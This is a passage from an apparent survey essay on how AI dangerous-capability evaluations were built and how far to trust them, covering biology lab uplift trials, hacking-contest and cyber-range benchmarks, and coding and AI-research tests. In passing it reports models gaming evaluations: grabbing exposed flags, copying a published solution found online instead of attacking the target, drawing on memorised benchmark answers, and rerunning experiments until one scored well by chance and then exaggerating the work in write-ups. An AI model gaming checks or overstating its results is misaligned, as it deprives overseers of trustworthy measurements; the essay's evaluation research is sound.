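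Participants in the trial had an easier task than a real attacker in some ways. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers separated and simplified parts of the work. In other ways their task was harder, because they could not study outside sessions or ask anyone for advice. The models dated from mid-2025 and often gave wrong answers about DNA. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

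### What forecasters expected

The low success rates surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

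Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists expected AI to add only about ten percentage points, so their main mistake was to overestimate what novices could do without it. High benchmark scores cannot explain that mistake, though they may have contributed to the general overestimate of AI's effect.

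The survey also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They evidently considered the trial one of several things relevant to the risk.

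They forecast that in repeats of the trial, 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

### Why AI helped more at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology tasks that involved no laboratory work, and found a much larger benefit from AI than the Active Site trial did. Better AI is unlikely to explain the difference, because the novices used models of roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

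Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding tasks. The tasks came from eight sets, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

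On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. With AI, the novices also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that allowed a comparison. These results don't show that AI made the novices better virologists, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, and most of the written results come from only ten novices.

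On many of these tasks, the model could produce the whole answer, and AI working alone often did better than novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. About four-fifths of the AI users got direct answers to key questions from the models. A novice could therefore score well by passing on an answer without understanding it, which is not possible when the task is to keep cells alive.

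The measured benefit of AI also depends on what novices can use without it. In one long virology task, everyone received the key research paper, and novices with AI did no better than those without it (53% with AI, 58% without). Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it. Both groups in the Active Site trial could watch instructional videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AI has less to add if ordinary websites already supply much of what a novice needs.

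Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a written test, because a wrong choice of materials can ruin everything that follows instead of losing one mark. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often could not recognise bad advice or think of the right follow-up question. They may not have used AI well either, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at keeping cells alive, so lack of use is probably not the main explanation.

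In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks. It examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

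However, many of those 56 had requested several options and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 who used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from this group, 41% of those with a workable approach succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

Some of the failures happened in the part of the work where AI should have been most useful, which weakens the simple explanation that AI helps with knowledge but not with hands-on work. Bad advice doesn't fully explain the failures either, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed. The 41% success rate in this group may also overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who found the right approach were probably already more capable.

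Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that basic laboratory skills are a minor barrier because novices can learn many of them within weeks. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and to high-school students who compete in biological engineering. But these people usually have teachers. In the Active Site trial, 45% of the internet-only group, who had no teacher, failed to keep cells alive to the required standard in eight weeks. Experience mattered more than Jia and colleagues' examples suggest, though less than some sceptics might have expected.

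### Tests and trials as steps on a ladder

Laboratory trials measure something much closer to the danger than question sets do, but SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives reasons to keep using question sets. It ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. SecureBio accepts that tests can leak into training data and that the link between scores and harm is poorly understood. But tests are cheap to repeat on every new model, and a poor score can help rule out a danger, provided the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

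SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in defending them. The argument is still good for models that score badly. It is less useful for the leading models, which now score well. For those models, it matters more whether anyone has checked the test against laboratory results.

Trials also have a timing problem, because new models can come out before a trial ends. In METR's essay, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial says that a team of four worked on it for more than a year and that four new leading models came out while it was running. The essay proposes a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks. Companies would use the benchmarks to test each new model between trials. According to the essay, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench.

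SecureBio suggests connecting biology tests to laboratory results by finding where AI helped or misled people during a trial, then testing later models on those points. Rodriguez and colleagues have started doing this. They found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made and cope better with poorly written requests. They expect future trials to show more benefit, which is plausible, but better advice in old conversations is not evidence that a novice would have finished the work.

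Reflection, an AI company, ran a more recent trial with people, but it tested only planning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Experts scored the plans on 14 points. The sample was small, one result was an outlier, and the findings were not statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The study was too small to support such a firm conclusion, and SecureBio warns against inferring that there is no risk from a trial that could not have detected it. Reflection says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

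### Help for novices or for experts

Even a large new trial with novices might involve the wrong people. SecureBio expects that the first attackers to succeed with AI will be people who could almost have managed without it. Someone with some training can ask better questions and notice a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. If SecureBio is right, AI could make such people dangerous well before trials show much benefit for novices.

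Some evidence suggests that trained people can use AI well in the laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, junior researchers successfully edited genes with help from CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans experiments and writes procedures. Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, models that use software tools over many steps, on tasks combining biology and programming. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts, and one wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA, though a person would still need access to the robot.

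The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber specialists, so a small change in what novices can do might matter more than a large change in what specialists can do. But the number of biology graduates suggests that people with partial training are numerous too. They may be the most important group to study, because they also have less left to learn than novices.

Novices are also easier to study. Researchers can recruit a hundred people with almost no laboratory experience and divide them into similar groups, while experts differ widely in what they already know. METR's essay adds that success is harder to define when experts attempt something new, and that research on dangerous subjects needs closer supervision. It urges researchers to pilot trials with experts now.

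Convenience only partly explains the focus on novices. When Active Site began its trial, Anthropic's threshold already referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and the mostly science-trained undergraduates who took part fit that description fairly well. The trial therefore addressed a danger that a developer had already named, but it did not show how much AI helps people with laboratory experience.

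## Hacking contests as the measure of cyberattack capability

Biology tests have to stop short of the dangerous act, but a cyberattack happens on computers, so testers can let a model carry one out if they have a harmless target. Security specialists had been building such targets for decades to use in hacking contests.

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams find and exploit deliberate flaws in programs and websites to reach a hidden string of text, the flag. According to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), the contests began at the DEF CON hacking conference in 1993 and take two main forms. In one, teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. In the other, known as Jeopardy style, they work through separate puzzles. AI researchers mostly reused the Jeopardy puzzles because they work just as well years later with no opponents present, whereas the other form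 needs somebody to defend.

### Reusing old puzzles

Shao and colleagues took their benchmark from New York University's annual hacking contest. They started with 568 old puzzles and confirmed that 200 could still be set up and solved. The puzzles appealed to them partly because a program can grade an attempt by checking the flag. Shao and colleagues also argue that a puzzle is a better test than a multiple-choice question because the model has to carry out a task rather than only recall facts. This is an advantage over WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which are multiple-choice.

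The archive still influenced what the benchmark covered. Of the 200 puzzles, 103 involve cryptography or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Some are more like brain-teasers than real attacks. In one, the solver gets a file of seemingly random numbers that is supposed to be a QR code.

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 harder problems from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, choosing recent ones because models were less likely to have seen them in training. The contests' records also gave them a ready-made measure of difficulty, the time the first human team took to solve each problem, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The organisers had published the problems with detailed solutions and data, which made the benchmark possible but also put the answers on the internet.

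Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a contest problem usually tests one skill, while a real attack may combine many. They maintain that carefully chosen problems can still be good proxies for real hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight 2024 models, solved seven of the 40 problems (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a problem that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

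By 2024, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were already testing models on contest problems, which they sorted into high-school, university and professional levels. These levels describe the people who enter the contests, not how much harm an attacker could do. Neither organisation published its problems, so outsiders could not easily repeat the tests, and Cybench was partly a response to this. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes contests as the most common way to test how well language models can attack computer systems. Meta later used 40 contest problems in its assessment of Code World Model.

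The thresholds in safety policies describe something quite different from hacking contests. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not mention contests, so OpenAI's staff have to judge what a test score implies about real systems. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming Astra model, given the strength of early results.

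### Lists of attack stages

Security practice also supplied existing ways to describe attacks. The Cyberattack Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages: researching the target, preparing a weapon, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing software, controlling it remotely, and carrying out the attacker's goal. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue, lists methods that real attackers have used. Defenders use both to decide where they can best interrupt an attack.

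Rodriguez and colleagues used these lists to ask where AI would help attackers most. They think the main risk is that AI will greatly reduce the cost of expensive stages, such as finding an unknown flaw, which can take an expert months. They propose tracking the cost of typical attacks over time, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

To choose which attacks to include, Google researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their sources included data Google already had on how known hacking groups used Gemini, its AI model. They settled on seven common types of attack, then used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble.

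This reasoning comes close to justifying a test on grounds other than convenience. But the team tested the model on 50 private contest-style challenges that another company, Pattern Labs, had already written. Phishing is first on the team's list of common attacks but is not among the representative techniques the challenges covered. One likely reason is that no flag can show whether an email would fool someone. The team also scored the model on how often it succeeded, not on how much time or money it would save an attacker.

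Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded on 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and related skills, 30% at writing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting weaknesses. Each percentage covers few challenges, so the ranking is uncertain. Most existing tests measured how well models exploit weaknesses, the skill on which Gemini scored lowest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that testers were neglecting evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in).

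Stage lists also end at different points. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen uses its own list of seven stages, which typically ends with control of the victim's network. Lockheed Martin's list also includes what the attacker does with that control, which causes most of the harm.

### How models got the flag

A correct flag proves that a model found the string, but not that it broke into the target. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the full logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 problems from four benchmarks. Two AI judges labelled every action and identified the first one that exploited the target. An attempt counted as real exploitation if the flag came from the target after that action.

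Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that the model had demonstrated real exploitation and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not. People also reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

The models obtained 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them by real exploitation. They worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, with no attack recorded in the logs, and got the remaining 16.2% through shortcuts. The table gives the median across the six models for each benchmark.

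| Benchmark | Attempts that obtained the flag | Flags won by real exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench was the hardest of the four benchmarks and had the largest share of shortcuts, at 31.0% of its flags, compared with 8.6% for CTFTiny. Robust CBC, the Cybench problem that took people the longest, took the first team to solve it almost 25 hours. All six models got its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought the models could do work that takes an expert team a day.

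Faulty set-ups may explain some of Cybench's poor result. In one attempt, the model could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. It also matters that several of the same researchers made CTFTiny, the benchmark that came out best.

Counting only real exploitation lowers the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changes which models look strongest. (The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they fit its counts only as percentage points.) This correction is probably too strict, because reasoning out the answer to a cryptography puzzle is a legitimate way to solve it.

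Exposed flags accounted for 151 of the shortcuts, and only 17 involved a solution that was memorized or looked up. This is fairly good news for contests, because designers can fix a problem that exposes its flag. But the method would probably miss a model that carried out a memorized published solution step by step, since the log would show a real attack.

Other evidence suggests that memory does matter. CTFusion, a study cited by Milner and colleagues, found that models solved 14.4% of the reused New York University problems but 6.3% of problems in live contests. In the same university's contests, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 final but scored no points in the 2023 final, which took place after its training data ended. Contests differ in difficulty, so memory may not explain the whole gap in either case.

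### Scores that were too low

Contest scores have also made models look less capable than they were. A model's score depends on the software around it, including the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets. Elicitation, the practice of drawing out a model's full ability, was often poor in early tests.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give two examples of benchmark scores that later rose. Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of task in its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, and a Google team raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the software. On InterCode-CTF, reported success rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. Milner and colleagues say that the 40% came from GPT-4 and the later result from the newer GPT-4o, so a better model may explain part of this gain. InterCode-CTF is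 also one of the benchmarks on which models later won many flags without real exploitation. The 40% figure was therefore probably too low as a measure of hacking ability, and the 92% figure may have been too high.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried paying outsiders to do the elicitation. In March 2025 they opened a contest to AI teams as well as people, with $7,500 in prizes. They picked problems they expected their own AI agent to solve about half the time. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19 of the 20 problems, and the best AI entry placed in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, although most of those teams solved nothing.

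That contest used only problems that an agent could solve without connecting to another machine. A larger contest the same month had a wider mix of problems, and the best AI entry solved 20 of 62. Palisade's best entry solved five, because about two-thirds of the problems required working with external machines, which its software could not do properly. Someone who saw only that result would have badly underestimated the model.

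Such an underestimate can quickly become a practical problem. In 2025, RAND gave both novices and more technical people up to eight hours and the best chatbots available that August, and they almost never solved its harder challenges. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and hardly any human help.

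The models were newer and could also act on their own, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes. One model also used progress that another had left on the target. RAND treats this as a worrying ability, though it must have made that challenge easier. Even so, the first study's reassuring result was out of date within a year.

A score that is too low is more dangerous for a safety policy than an inflated one, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. Companies often use a low score to argue that a model does not need extra safeguards, so an underestimate can lead a company to release a model that it should have restricted.

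### Simulated networks

By 2026, models were solving most contest-style problems, so testers needed something harder. AISI had built two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long attack. The first, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

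*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed in the scenario The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic restricted access, then became the first to complete The Last Ones. The version AISI tested in April 2026 succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but never completed Cooling Tower.

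The networks in AISI's tests were small and had no defenders, and the model already had access at the start, so the tests didn't cover the early stages of an attack or the need to avoid detection. But AISI thought models would do better with more computing power than it allowed them, so the results may understate what they could do on these networks.

The early ranges also resembled contests in that their designers had planted a way in. Someone solving a puzzle can keep trying because they know it has a solution, whereas a real attacker does not know whether there is a way in and has to decide when to give up.

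AISI gave Zero Energy, its hardest range, stronger security and did not plant an attack route in it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

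The result is strong evidence that the models can get through a protected network on their own, but convenience influenced this test too. AISI switched off a main Windows protection because it did not work well inside the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a modern organisation. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.

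### Flaws in real software

Another way to get beyond puzzles is to test models on flaws in software that people use. In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 cases and GPT-5.5 on 120.

ExploitGym gives the model a flaw to exploit, so these results do not show how well either model can find flaws, which is a separate ability. AISI said that, by May 2026, defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, but it gave no figures.

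In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American and British government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a known flaw. ExploitBench soon became too easy for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but only 39% on a version made from flaws reported in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

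The testing company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels evidently do not match what models find difficult. This makes it risky to infer from the labels how close a model is to the next level.

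### Defenders, stealth and cost

RAND concluded that contests may be close to saturation and that tests now need active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond. It also pointed out that testing only attackers ignores how much AI may help defenders. But tests with defenders cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI said in May 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

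Testers have made some progress on stealth. Irregular includes challenges about evading detection, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of simulated networks, found that models could get past some of the defences on individual machines. Persistence is harder to test because a spy may want to stay inside a network for months, while GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy typically lasted less than two days.

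Convenience explains much of the early reliance on puzzles. Contests with live defenders already existed, and in 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held one where machines found and repaired flaws in real time. But without hints, the models tested on Cybench in 2024 failed every puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, so a more realistic and expensive test would probably have revealed little about them. The puzzles were a sensible place to start, although people trusted low scores more than they should have.

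The archives of contest puzzles mainly affected which parts of a cyberattack testers measured first. They do not seem to have changed what people meant by a dangerous cyberattack. The lists of attack stages were in use before Cybench and already included stealth and persistence. When the contests became too easy for models, testers moved towards that older, broader idea of an attack.

Contests and ranges also rest on the assumption that a model is more dangerous if it can break into a harder target. The testers choose the target, so the model never has to decide whom to attack or whether the attack is worth the money. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-based security testing, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that new benchmarks should measure the effort and cost of longer attacks. AISI and RAND now report what their runs cost, but those figures do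 not show how much an attacker would save by using a model instead of hiring people.

A model could make cyberattacks much more common without being able to solve Cybench's hardest problems, and a test built around one difficult target would not detect that ability. Recent attacks suggest that this gap matters. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which companies were repairing flaws. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used cheap models and widely available tools, rather than new weaknesses, to attack faster and on a larger scale. Organisations that had neglected basic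 security were the most exposed.

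## Code with ready-made tests as the measure of autonomy and AI research

Hacking puzzles are easy to grade because a program can check for the flag. Ordinary software can often be graded automatically too, because programmers who fix a fault in a shared project usually also write tests, short programs that fail if the fault is still there. AI researchers reused these tests to grade models' programming, and OpenAI later treated the results as evidence about whether a model could act on its own.

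### Bug reports that came with answers

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub into 2,294 programming tasks. Users of these projects report faults and request features in public posts called issues. Programmers propose code changes to resolve these issues, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. Each task pairs an issue with the change that resolved it.

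The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, so it checks whether the model solved the problem. The other set passed before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model broke something that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

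SWE-bench was easy to build because contributors to open-source projects had already found the problems, solved them and written the tests. Anyone can grade a new model by running the tests again, which is quick and needs no human judgement. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Jimenez and colleagues wanted to measure software engineering, not danger, although they described progress on the benchmark as a step towards more "autonomous" models.

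### Fixing bugs as evidence of autonomy

In 2024, OpenAI's safety policy had a risk category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help as "a key component" of that category's Medium level. The company considered SWE-bench relevant but found that unfair tasks made scores too low. In one task, a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to add a warning worded exactly as the original programmers had agreed in a discussion the model could not see.

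OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a larger share of easy tasks does not fully explain the increase.

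OpenAI therefore put a good deal of work into a benchmark that had taken little effort to make. The developers were checking whether each task tested programming fairly, but they were not asked to judge whether programming tasks were a good way to measure autonomy.

Of the dangers Shevlane and colleagues listed, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation were the closest to bug fixing. A model fixing a bug works without help between reading the issue and submitting a change, but a person has chosen the goal, set up the computer and supplied the code. The model does not have to escape anyone's control, pay for its own computing or decide what to do next. The tasks are also short. OpenAI's developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a person less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour.

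Bug fixing is still relevant, because a model that cannot repair a small fault would probably struggle to keep itself running on computers it had to manage alone. A low score was therefore more informative than a high one, as with WMDP. OpenAI acknowledged that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the Medium level, and used it alongside other tests.

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold in the current policy's AI Self-Improvement category. METR considered its own measurement of the model unreliable, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Coding tests fit this category better than they fit autonomy, since a lot of AI research consists of writing software. Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development as a danger in its own right several months before SWE-bench came out, which suggests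 that the tests did not reshape the concept.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI picked 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

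They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that were a matter of choice, such as a function name that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue had not requested.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

Because OpenAI picked tasks that its model tended to fail, flaws are probably less common in the rest of the set. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500.

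Models had also seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the issue word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the later version of the software that introduced that setting. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

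A later score fits that conclusion. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The model therefore failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered seriously flawed. It may have been good at guessing what the original programmers would do, but memory is probably part of the explanation.

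OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks but also takes them from the histories of software projects. The company had some evidence that models had memorised less of it. Over eight months, the leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

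OpenAI now blames the benchmarks' faults on the source of their tasks. Programmers wrote the issues and tests to work together, often over long discussions, so a problem's description and its tests do not always match. The company wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models. It reached that view only after replacing one set of recycled tasks with another, which suggests that ready-made material remained attractive even after its faults were known.

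### When people judge the whole change

A change to a program can pass every test and still be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none good enough to merge as it stood.

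Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the existing tests had missed.

That study was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model would have an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34%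 of its changes.

Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic problems, but others did not fix the original fault or broke other parts of the program.

The models had one attempt at each task, while human programmers can usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved since. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards the research group applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and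 GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

A maintainer's approval may also be the wrong standard for measuring danger. A criminal using a model to write malware needs the code to work and has little reason to care about documentation, so the automatic tests may be a better measure. Maintainers' standards are more relevant to AI research inside a company, where other people have to build on the code.

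Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. METR suggests that models may therefore do better on work that a program can grade than on other work. If so, the convenience of automatic grading affects what models learn as well as what testers measure, and benchmarks will tend to make models look more useful than they are.

### AI research as a number to improve

Tests of AI research ability also began with tasks that a program could score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of them. MLE-Bench, for example, uses 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. These competitions already had scoring rules and results from human contestants. In PostTrainBench, a model has to train small language models to do better on sets of questions.

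AI companies use similar tasks. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company, OpenAI has tested models on speeding up the training of a small language model, using one chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect tested 18 models on a related challenge in 153 attempts, some lasting up to eight days. It liked the quick feedback but was not convinced that the winning methods would help train real models.

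Testers have measured uplift in the same way. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

All these tasks come with a goal and a measure of success, but researchers also have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that METR has acknowledged a similar limitation in its own suite of longer tasks, where automatic scoring tends to "reduce task open-endedness".

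AI researchers were asking for broader tests before models had exhausted the old ones. When David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), they asked for harder, more open-ended tasks, although the best systems then solved only 20% of the original SWE-bench.

### Three attempts to measure judgement

In 2026, three groups tried to measure more of what researchers do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen.

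GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their work in their write-ups. Newer models that already knew the paper did better but did not match its result.

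Kirgis and colleagues removed the fixed score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

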